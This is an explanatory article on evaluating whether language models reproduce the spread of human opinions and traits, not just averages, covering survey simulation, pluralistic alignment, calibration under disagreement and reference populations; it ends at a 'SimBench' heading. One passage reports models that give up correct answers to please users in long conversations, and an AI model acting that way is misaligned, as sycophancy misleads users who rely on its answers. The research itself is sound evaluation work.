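# Evaluating whether AI models preserve the spread of an attribute, not just its average

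## Averages, spread and what it means to preserve it

Researchers increasingly use large language models in place of people. Social scientists give them survey questions, and market researchers test questionnaires on them before paying for a human sample. Evaluators usually judge how well a model represents a population by comparing its average answer with the average human answer. A model can match the human average while reproducing almost none of the disagreement among the people it stands in for. To find out whether a model preserves that disagreement, evaluators need to compare whole distributions of answers.

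Take a statement that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The public is split over it. A model that answers the same question many times nearly always picks the middle:

| Share giving each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.61 |
| Model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 0.45 |

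The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Among the people, 60% sit two points from the mean and 20% sit one point away, so the variance is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The model's variance is 0.2. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the answers. The SD is 1.61 for the people and 0.45 for the model, which is 28% of the human figure. Anyone who planned a policy from the model's answers would wrongly expect the public to be lukewarm, when it is divided.

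An attribute, or trait, is anything an evaluator can measure on each answer or respondent: an opinion, a personality score, a writing style, a choice in a game. Its spread is how much the values vary around their average, including the shape and tails of the distribution. The SD doesn't determine the shape. Shares of 0.325, 0, 0.35, 0 and 0.325 also give a mean of 3 and an SD of 1.61, yet nobody in that population mildly agrees or mildly disagrees. Spread can be too narrow or too wide only relative to a reference population, the named group of people whose answers the model's are compared with. The spread of the model in the table might be about right for a group with no strong views on the matter.

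A language model's distribution comes from how it generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program then draws one. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. Sampling temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At zero, the program always picks the most likely piece, and higher values give unlikely pieces more of a chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores this setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A persona is a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican, that the model receives with an instruction to answer as that person.

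### Where variation comes from

A thousand pooled answers from a model will nearly always vary somewhat. Whether that variation reflects differences among people depends on its source, and evaluations often lump several sources together.

Human survey answers vary partly because people differ from one another in lasting ways, and partly because the same person does not always give the same answer twice. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) sets out the survey theory behind this. Classical test theory writes an observed answer as X = T + E, a true score plus measurement error, while the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) modelled an answer as an average over whatever considerations come to mind. On either account, a one-off survey shows more spread than people's settled opinions have. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measures the difference using a dataset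 in which the same people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance around each question's average persisted and 39% did not. Scores that combine several questions tend to be steadier, since the errors partly cancel. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a repeatability of 0.78, taken from published human studies, as its reference for such scores, where 1 means perfect repeatability.

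A model adds variation of its own, some of it from running the same prompt more than once, though this part can be small. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses, so repeated forecasts from the same input contributed little.

Changes of wording can matter much more. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. They repeated one prompt ten times, tried thirty versions of the instructions, and compared the variation from each with the differences between the models' average answers. In 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question, the combined variation from repeats and rewordings was larger than the differences between models. They combined the two by adding their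 SDs, which overstates the total noise if the two are independent. On a ten-point question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its reference answer under 25 of 29 rewordings, and its answers had an SD of 1.23 across the versions. An evaluator who pooled these answers would find spread that came from the wording of the prompt, not from differences between people.

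*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended writing, distinguishes repetition within one model from similarity across models. The first can occur without the second. If twenty models each repeated a single answer, but the answer differed between models, their pooled outputs would show variety that no user of just one model would see.

How much each source contributes depends heavily on what the experimenter varies. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models filled in a questionnaire on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with three wordings of each persona and fifty runs per combination. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the scores, the model for 0.3%, the wording for 0.5% and everything left over, chiefly variation between runs, for 6.8%. The persona's large share partly reflects the choice of personas, which ranged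 from almost no symptoms to severe ones, with average scores between 1.2 and 29 on a 36-point scale. A set of ordinary people with milder differences would leave the other sources a larger share.

The source of the spread also matters because different simulated populations can produce identical totals. Suppose a better model exactly reproduces the human row of the opening table. Its 100 personas might each have a fixed answer, with 30 always choosing 1, 10 always choosing 2, and so on. Or they might be interchangeable, each answering at random in those proportions. Researchers could not distinguish these populations from one round of the survey. In a second round, personas in the first population would repeat their answers, while those in the second would answer independently of their earlier choices.

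Real people fall somewhere between, and the usual ways of adding variety to a simulation seem to make its answers more random. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and personas with life stories. With one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the simulated respondents' answers were only 33–59% as repeatable as those of real people surveyed twice, ten days apart.

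### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn, Mao and Lee distinguish three standards for a simulation. Mean fidelity requires the model's average answer to each question to match the human average. Distributional fidelity requires the model's answers to each question to have the same spread and shape around that average as the human answers. Individual fidelity also requires each simulated person to deviate from the average as the matching real person does. The narrow model in the opening table has only mean fidelity.

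A model can have distributional fidelity without individual fidelity. For example, ten respondents might answer 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, matching the human shares in the table. A model that predicts every answer correctly meets all three standards. If we shuffle its predictions at random among the ten people, the mean is still 3, the SD is still 1.61 and every share is unchanged, but a prediction no longer carries any information about the person it is assigned to.

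In the same example, a prediction misses the real answer by 1.8 points on average after a random shuffle, while a model that predicts 3 for everybody misses by only 1.4. A plain accuracy score therefore ranks a model with no spread above one with a perfect distribution. Ahn and colleagues note more generally that identical predictions for every participant can score well on such measures. In all four of their datasets, the average answer of other people predicted individuals better than the model did.

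Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure the size of the spread. If a model shrank each person's deviation from the average to a quarter of its size, its answers would still correlate perfectly with the human answers, but the model's SD would be 0.40. An evaluation therefore needs to check correlation and spread separately.

Distributional fidelity also covers only one question at a time, so a simulated public could match the human shares on every question and still combine the answers wrongly within each person. Bang and colleagues found that answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among personas as among people. Adjusting each question's shares to the human totals left these correlations well above the human level.

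The standard a model has to meet depends on its use. Estimating a population average requires only mean fidelity, and a simulation with too little spread can sometimes still show the outline of a pattern. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reproduced the human peaks at 33, 50 and 66 but chose the numbers around them far less often than people did. Its results may be enough to identify the popular guesses, but they can't be used to estimate what proportion of players make them.

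### Three kinds of pluralism

Fidelity is a standard for simulations. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, has a related vocabulary for describing whose views a model reflects. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one that a substantial part of the population accepts. Such a model preserves the range of views but not how common each one is. Its reply to the opening question would set out the case for strong agreement whether 30% of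 people held that view or 8%. The researchers see a risk of false balance if the range of reasonable answers is badly chosen, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

A steerably pluralistic model takes a requested perspective and answers faithfully from it. Steerability alone does not ensure that a model preserves spread. A model could give a convincing 5 when asked to speak for supporters and a convincing 1 for opponents, but a 3 whenever it is asked for neither. Steering still affects spread in persona simulations, which build distributions from many steered answers. The result depends on the mix of personas and on how much the model's answers vary within each group, since members of any group disagree among themselves. Describing personas with attributes that are too broad invites stereotypes.

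Distributional pluralism is the kind of pluralism that directly concerns spread. A model has it if, for a given prompt, the model is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. This is close to distributional fidelity, but defined by the model's answer probabilities. Evaluators often compare average responses to see which group a model resembles. Sorensen and colleagues argue for comparing distributions instead, because groups and models both have a distribution of responses.

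They don't recommend the property everywhere. It needs a target population, and it is unclear who that would be for a general-purpose chatbot. It also makes a model express common opinions often, even harmful ones, and adds randomness that a customer-support system, for instance, should not have. It is also in tension with Overton pluralism, because a model that states one view at a time, in proportion to its popularity, will usually leave out most of the Overton window in any single reply.

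### What published studies measure

Most studies that use simulated respondents check nothing beyond averages. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers that proposed, used or tested them. Sixteen were critiques, nine were commentaries or reviews, and the other 52 were empirical papers that applied the method. The reviewers classed each empirical paper by the strongest check it reported. Thirty-five tested nothing beyond means or similar group-level figures, 11 tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

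The reviewers counted a paper as testing distributions only if it reported a measure or statistical test of spread or shape. A histogram of human and model answers side by side was not enough, and a looser rule would move some papers up a level. The review also left out critiques of the method, which contain much of the published work on narrow answers. The count therefore describes how people who favour the method validate it, and the reviewers do not claim that their pool of papers represents the whole field.

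Papers that test the distribution do not always find that the model reproduces it. Among the 11 papers, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that standard deviations within experimental groups were 45% below the human level for GPT-4 and 52% below for Claude. Maier and colleagues (2025) reported a similarity of up to 0.92 between human and model distributions, where 1 is a perfect match, but only when the model wrote free text that they then mapped onto a rating scale. When the model gave ratings directly, similarity was between 0.26 and 0.46.

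A smaller review by Wu and colleagues had similar findings. It covered 21 influential simulation papers from 2023 to 2025, including work on markets, social networks and games. Fourteen compared their results with some record of human behaviour. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found less variance in the models than among people. Nine of the 21 papers studied topics that depend on people differing from one another, such as polarisation or market dynamics, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

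## Which traits should keep their spread

A narrow distribution is a fault only if the trait should vary more. Suppose one person in five thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. A chatbot that gives this answer to a fifth of its users is faulty, but so is a simulation of quiz contestants in which everyone answers Canberra. Evaluators therefore need to set a target spread for each trait before they measure anything, and in most cases they can do so by answering three questions.

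The first is where the human variation comes from. People may give different answers because they reasonably weigh values differently, have different tastes, live in different circumstances, make mistakes or are willing to do wrong. One set of answers can reflect several of these causes. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate moral scenarios, including some that other researchers had reworded into near nonsense, such as one about somebody rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing, and their ratings of them had an average SD of 1.66, compared with 1.30 for the originals. Some of the extra spread probably came from confusion rather than moral disagreement.

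Which of these sources of spread a model should reproduce depends on its task. A model that simulates people should normally reproduce all of them, including mistakes, while one that answers a user should reproduce only some. A model that estimates what people think should give the same distribution every time, such as "30% would strongly agree", so a lack of variation between repeated runs is not a fault.

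The last question is where the variety should appear. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within one answer that sets out several views, and observes that current models tend to provide the second at the expense of the first. A third option is variety on request. Anthropic's stated policy for its Claude models combines the last two. On political questions, Claude should offer several perspectives where people lack consensus, avoid giving unsolicited opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Comparing Claude's repeated survey answers with public opinion would not test whether it follows that policy.

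People who build products on language models also want to control variety, not just increase it. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), they wanted the meaning of outputs to stay consistent while style and phrasing could vary.

### Targets trait by trait

The table applies these questions to seven kinds of trait. The SD ratio is the model's SD divided by the human SD.

| Trait | Target when answering a user | Target when simulating people | Statistic | What failure looks like |
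|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | Collapse to the correct answer | Match the human shares, including wrong answers | Accuracy over repeated runs; share of each wrong answer | The chatbot's answer changes between runs; simulated people know everything |
| Contested political and moral views | Cover the range in one answer, or argue one view on request | Match the human shares | Proportion of reasonable views covered; distance between model and human shares | One side's view appears to be the only one; a divided public looks lukewarm |
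| Tastes and creative ideas | Cover the range across answers | Match the human shares | Number of meaningfully different answers in a fixed number of tries | Every user gets the same joke |
| Personality | Collapse to a steady manner, unless the user asks for another | Match the human spread | SD between runs; SD ratio across simulated people | The assistant's manner drifts; simulated people are all equally agreeable |
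| Abilities and mistakes | Collapse to the best performance available | Match the distribution of scores and errors | Error rate; SD ratio of scores; share of each mistake | The assistant copies common errors; simulated pupils all get top marks |
| Decisions about similar cases | Collapse to one decision for the same relevant facts | Match the spread among human decision-makers | Variance between runs on the same case | An applicant's result depends on the run |
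| Harmful conduct | Keep the bad tail near zero | Match the human rate, inside the study only | Rate of harmful answers, with an upper limit on the true rate | A good average hides rare, dangerous answers |

Deciding that a fact is settled takes some care. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. Large majorities can be wrong, so evidence should take priority where it exists. Some factual questions also have more than one correct answer because they are ambiguous. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?", to which the answer is Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump from then on. A model that confidently names only one is consistent, but its answer is incomplete.

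Political questions often combine facts with values. Evidence bears on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, even if that evidence is mixed, but whether the higher pay is worth any lost jobs is a matter of values. Evaluators should test the two parts separately, since a model can misstate the evidence while presenting both sides' values fairly. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists four ways a single answer can approach neutrality: refusing, avoiding the political part, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and labelling a biased answer as biased. According to the summary in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), in tests of nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusal was perfectly safe but not very useful. Presenting the reasonable viewpoints scored high on fairness but risked overloading the reader.

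A chatbot has little reason to match human frequencies in tastes and creative ideas. A user who wants ideas for a birthday present benefits from several good and different ones, even if the model doesn't suggest each as often as people do. Dhingra notes that different users should get different conversations, suited to their own preferences, while any one user should find the model consistent. Too much tailoring, though, narrows what a user sees, because the system recommends only what that user already likes.

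A simulation of people's abilities needs to match more than their average score. A teacher who tries out an exam on simulated pupils wants to know which questions real pupils will get wrong, and how. Even a simulation that reproduced the distribution of total marks would be useless for this if its pupils made random errors instead of the usual mistakes.

For decisions such as hiring and grading, an evaluator needs to check two kinds of variance. If a model marks the same essay ten times, the marks should barely differ, but they should differ a lot across essays of different quality. A model that gives every essay a B is consistent, but its marks don't distinguish good essays from bad ones. Whether two cases count as the same also depends on which facts are relevant. Changing an applicant's name should not affect the result, but in medicine, as Dhingra notes, leaving out age or race to avoid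 stereotypes can make a diagnosis less accurate.

Consistency has a drawback when many institutions use the same model. Sorensen and colleagues cite work showing that an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, leads to more unfairness. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects at one company will be wrongly rejected at every other company that uses it. We can want each employer to treat similar applicants alike and also want employers to differ from one another. Adding randomness to a single model is a poor way to achieve both, because each employer would then treat similar applicants differently.

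For harmful conduct, the average is almost irrelevant. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. The test also has to vary the prompts because, as Dhingra says, refusals need to hold up under paraphrase, translation and role play. Simulations are an exception: a study of tax evasion needs some simulated people to cheat, because making everybody honest will lead to the wrong conclusion about enforcement.

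### Disagreement and uncertainty

A model that outputs the figure 70% might be 70% sure that a fact is true, or it might estimate that 70% of people hold an opinion. More evidence should move its probability for the fact towards 0 or 100%, but its estimate of public opinion should settle on the real share, which may well be 70%.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and reality, has two meanings. On factual questions, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Checking this takes many questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. On questions where people disagree, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the share of people who give each answer. Researchers can check this on a single question by surveying enough people.

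*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that aiming for one kind of calibration can damage the other. Image classifiers and similar systems usually learn from labels that most annotators chose. The researchers built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, annotators would choose one label 70% of the time and another 30%, so a majority vote always gives the first. The researchers trained a small network on the majority labels, then adjusted its confidence with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant.

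The correction cut the network's calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators. Every point in the middle cluster had the same majority label, so the correction rewarded the network for approaching 100% confidence there, even though only 70% of annotators agreed. No correction method can meet both targets. Across four more realistic benchmarks, the best of the researchers' alternatives, which uses the full distribution of labels, cut the error against randomly drawn labels by 55–87% compared with temperature scaling. Another of their methods needs only one randomly chosen annotator's label per example, and did as well as fitting to the full distribution.

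Even the second measure is too lenient for evaluating spread, because it averages over questions. Suppose people split 90/10 on half the questions and 50/50 on the rest, and a model predicts 70/30 every time. On average, 70% of people agree with the model's top answer, so the model counts as perfectly calibrated even though its predicted split is wrong on every question. Tao and colleagues also use scoring rules that avoid this problem, because a model can optimise them only by matching the distribution for each example.

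*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model is not meaningfully calibrated if it is confident in one label when people are evenly split, even if it picks the majority's choice. That is right when the label records an opinion or an ambiguous meaning, but more doubtful for cases like skin lesions, one of the examples Tao and colleagues use. Dermatologists may disagree about whether a lesion is malignant, but a biopsy can often settle the matter, and a model that can detect more in the image than they can should be more confident than they are. Their disagreement measures how hard the case is, and a diagnostic tool should not aim to match it.

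Nor can evaluators use a model's hesitation as a substitute for human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the two on photographs of objects and facial expressions and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55. Dillion and colleagues found a similar gap with language models and 144 moral scenarios, which 727 Americans had rated. They asked three OpenAI models to rate each scenario, to say how confident they were in their rating, and to estimate the SD of the human ratings:

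| Correlation between | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated SD and actual human SD | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Confidence and actual human SD | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Confidence and the model's own error | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

A useful confidence score would be clearly lower where error is higher. GPT-4o-mini was more confident where it was more wrong, and GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average. All three models' confidence partly reflected human disagreement, falling where people disagreed more. GPT-5's confidence was also somewhat related to how well it predicted the whole distribution, with correlations of −0.33 to −0.40 with three measures of error, but the older models' confidence was not. An evaluator who wants to measure disagreement should ask the model about it directly rather than infer it from confidence.

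### Sorting tasks by the variety they need

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, built a test on the idea that the variety needed depends on the task. They sorted requests into eight categories and specified, for each, what would make two answers meaningfully different to a user. Two solutions to a maths problem count as different if they use different methods, and two stories if they differ in elements such as plot or tone, but different wording alone isn't enough.

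The researchers checked these definitions with 22 annotators, who judged 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers. Half the annotators saw the definition for the relevant category, and half decided for themselves what counted as a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Language models using the definitions correlated with the unguided group's verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a measure based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary. The definitions are less well supported for creative writing, where variety matters a great deal, because the annotators agreed with one another least there.

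In the main experiment, five models answered 344 prompts five times each under several sampling methods. The table gives the average number of meaningfully different answers out of five for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. "Plain repeats" means running the same prompt again. For the other two columns, the model was shown its earlier answers and asked either for a different response or for one that differed in a specified way.

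| Type of request | What should vary | Plain repeats | Asked for a different response | Told what should vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | Nothing | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Question with many correct answers | The answer | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice | The option | 2.14 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | The method | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Practical or design problem | The solution or method | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
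| Encyclopedia question | The factual perspective | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | Elements such as plot, tone or genre | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

Repeating the prompt unchanged gave almost no variety, even on creative writing and advice. The general request for variety helped, but it also produced extra answers to questions with only one answer. Specifying what should vary avoided this problem and increased variety on most of the open tasks. That gain comes partly from the test design, because the prompts told the model to vary the same things the judges counted.

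Jain and colleagues also question the common belief that variety reduces quality. The drop in quality looked large when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general-purpose scoring model. It nearly disappeared for GPT-4o when they used their own definitions of variety and a separate quality checklist for each prompt. The drop was clearer in the two small open models, which categorized only 46% and 56% of prompts correctly, compared with 82–86% for the commercial models.

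These counts measure how many different answers a model gives, not whether the answers have the right distribution. One prompt asks for the roll of an imaginary six-sided die. Five rolls of a real die show about 3.6 different numbers on average, so a model that gives five different numbers gets the highest score even though it varies more than a die usually would. On the factual questions, reducing variation can remove a sign that the model does not know the answer. Most of these questions came from a set chosen for its difficulty, on which GPT-4o answers fewer than 40% correctly. When the questions were repeated without added instructions, it gave 2.1 different answers on average. Telling it to keep its answer the same reduced this to about 1.1, but its accuracy often stayed the same, so on many questions it was now repeating one wrong answer.

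The taxonomy places each prompt in one category, although a single request can call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra's framework, which reports no experiments, allows for this. It sorts the norms for variety into four contexts. Variation counts as error in the epistemic context, where the aim is factual accuracy, and as a breach of the rules in the safety context. In the interactional context, which covers creative work and conversation, users value variation. In the societal context, where the aim is fair representation, a lack of variation erases or stereotypes groups.

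Dhingra applies the framework to a question about managing severe chronic pain. The medical facts and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the answer should offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. An evaluator would therefore have to score these parts separately, because a single diversity score for the whole answer would mean little.

Training a model for one context can also make it behave worse in another. Dhingra cites findings that scoring models used in safety training penalise African American English, and that models that try too hard to please users give up correct answers during long conversations. The framework identifies such conflicts but, as Dhingra acknowledges, provides no method for resolving them, and the four contexts are not a complete list.

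### Should answers match population shares?

A simulation of a population is meant to match the share of people with each trait or opinion. Asking a chatbot to do the same is much more controversial. If 30% of the public would tell a worried employee to report a colleague, a chatbot that matched the public would give that advice in 30% of such conversations.

One objection to preserving the spread is that minorities would get only proportional weight, so most users would never see a view that 8% of people hold. But the common alternatives can give minorities even less. A model that always states the majority view gives them no weight, and averaging can give them less than their share. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal to choose how self-driving cars should act in unavoidable accidents by representing each person's preferences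 as a list of weights and averaging the lists. In their model of one majority and one minority group, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputed cases if the groups disagree on half of all cases, but only about 13% if they disagree on five-sixths. Letting one randomly drawn person decide each case would give the minority 30%. Where even that is too little, a designer can weight some people more heavily. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this for moderating online communities, where under-represented users sometimes face extra harassment.

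Matching shares can also reproduce prejudice and error. Sorensen and colleagues concede this and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. This gives up part of the original aim, because somebody must decide what is reasonable and the result no longer matches the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises a problem that such a filter would not remove: inequality helps shape what people say they think, so even a distribution of acceptable views can preserve existing exclusions while looking neutral.

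The same critique raises the question of whose shares a model should match: those of users worldwide, a local community, experts or historically marginalised groups. Opinions also change over time. Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions, nobody has recorded how often people give each answer. If evaluators name the population and the survey date, readers can at least see and challenge the choice. Where there are no data, a range of views is a more realistic target than matching shares.

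Perhaps the most serious objection to preserving spread in a chatbot is that chance would decide what each user hears. Two employees with the same problem could get opposite advice. Social choice theorists have studied a similar rule called random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) defends the rule, arguing that everybody has a chance of getting their way and that over many decisions everybody gets a turn. This defense has some force for a group that repeatedly makes decisions together, but little for somebody who asks a chatbot for advice once.

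The rule can also miss good compromises. Suppose ten equal groups each have a favourite option, worth 1 to them and nothing to anybody else, and everyone values an eleventh option at 0.9. Because the rule follows a random person's first choice, it never selects the eleventh option, and people get 0.1 on average instead of 0.9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of options, even when voters' choices are partly random. The result concerns decisions that bind everybody, so it is a stronger objection to using the rule for a shared policy than for separate conversations.

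A chatbot can describe the disagreement in one answer, including roughly how many people hold each view, so that every user gets the same information instead of one view drawn at random. Such an answer is longer, and it is accurate only if the model estimates the shares well.

Giving a single default answer, or refusing to answer, is also a choice among values, so neither is neutral. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a pluralistic answer may never be completely neutral either, but think it can be fairer. A single answer often leaves out many people. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined a collection of international survey questions, country by country, and found that in 56.8% of cases no answer had more than 60% support, so any single answer in those cases would differ from what at least 40% of respondents said.

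Developers already make such choices. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review its models' behavior on value-sensitive subjects, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. It made some of the changes the comparison suggested and left out others for practical reasons. The outcome was still one set of rules for everybody, and it too depended on which people the company asked. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

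## Choosing the human population to compare with

To tell whether a model's answers vary too little, evaluators need a reference distribution, which is the share of the reference population that gives each answer. Most take it from a survey. Turning interviews into shares involves several choices that can change the reference distribution's spread.

### From interviews to shares

Survey researchers start with a sampling frame, the list or procedure they use to draw respondents. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, sampled people for its surveys on religion in Asia. Pew divided each country into areas such as provinces, picked places within them at random and then selected households. An online panel would have missed people who never go online.

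The next steps use an example question from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has repeated many of its questions around the world since 1981. Interviewers asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country, with four possible answers. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) removed invalid answers such as "don't know", weighted the rest to match the population, and calculated the share for each option.

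Suppose interviewers reach 1,000 people, and 100 of them give no valid answer. Half of the other 900 live in cities, compared with a third of the population. If 225 of the 450 city dwellers and 135 of the 450 rural people answer "very bad", the raw share is 360 out of 900, or 40%. Weighting each city dweller by 2/3 and each rural respondent by 4/3 corrects for the surplus of city dwellers. The weighted share is (225 × 2/3 + 135 × 4/3) / 900, or 36.7%.

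These are the real final shares from two rounds of the survey. The last column scores the answers from 1 to 4:

| Bangladesh | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 70.1% | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 13.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% | 1.07 |

The spread of answers grew by about two-thirds between 1996 and 2018. A model that reproduced the 1996 answers perfectly would have an SD ratio of 0.60 against the 2018 survey, so the same output could look perfect or far too narrow depending on the survey year. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that recorded only the top answer would not have shown the change.

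Researchers disagree about what to do with missing answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) left refusals out of the distribution and compared human and model refusal rates separately. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) kept "Don't know" among the options. In the invented sample, keeping the 100 missing answers would lower the raw share of "very bad" from 40% to 36%.

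The choice matters most when many people have no opinion. The newest WVS wave asks whether artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity, and *Conditional Values* (2026) explains that it has separate codes for people who have not heard of AI, don't know or give no answer. An evaluator who drops the first group is comparing the model only with people who have heard of AI.

Even the date of the human data can be unclear, because a WVS wave takes years. Wave 7 officially ran from 2017 to 2022, but the files used in *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) contain national surveys from as late as 2023. Evaluators should therefore give each country's interview year as well as the wave.

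### Naming the objective and the population

Sorensen and colleagues' three kinds of pluralism describe what a model should do with disagreement, but not whose disagreement it is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim about pluralism must specify both. Matching how often Kenyans give each answer is a different task from representing the views of older Kenyans accurately, even if both use data from the same survey. A model can also match a national total but be wrong about every group within it, if the errors cancel out.

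They reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, and 29 specified both an objective and a human population clearly enough to classify. Some tested more than one combination, so the 29 papers produced 38 entries in a table of nine cells:

| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: cover the reasonable views | 4 | None | None |
| Steerable: take a requested perspective | None | 7 | 9 |
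| Distributional: match the shares | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A paper counted under "subgroup" only if it compared the model's answers with the subgroup's own. Mentioning age or religion in a prompt was not enough.

No paper in the review tested whether a model covers the range of views that people in a particular country or group find reasonable. This gap matters because a view that is mainstream in one country may be almost unheard of in another. The empty steerable cell matters less, because a request to take a perspective usually specifies something narrower than a whole population. The table also depends on a classification that had no independent second coder, and Wu and Bodhwani don't present the empty cells as proof that nobody has studied these combinations.

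### What the main datasets allow

The datasets OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) and GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus et al., 2023) set the pattern for later work. WorldValuesBench (2024) uses World Values Survey data to test predictions for people with given characteristics.

| Dataset | Questions | Populations it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498, from 15 Pew polls | The US public and 60 groups within it | One country, in English |
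| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556, from Pew and the WVS | Countries | Country totals only, so no groups within countries |
| WVS wave 7 | The original questionnaire | 66 countries and regions, and groups within them | Most interviews are several years old |
| WorldValuesBench | Drawn from the WVS | Demographic groups, including combinations | Does not test countries separately |

Both 2023 studies found large mismatches. On most topics, the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

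Santurkar and colleagues warn against optimising models for their dataset, and point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

### SimBench

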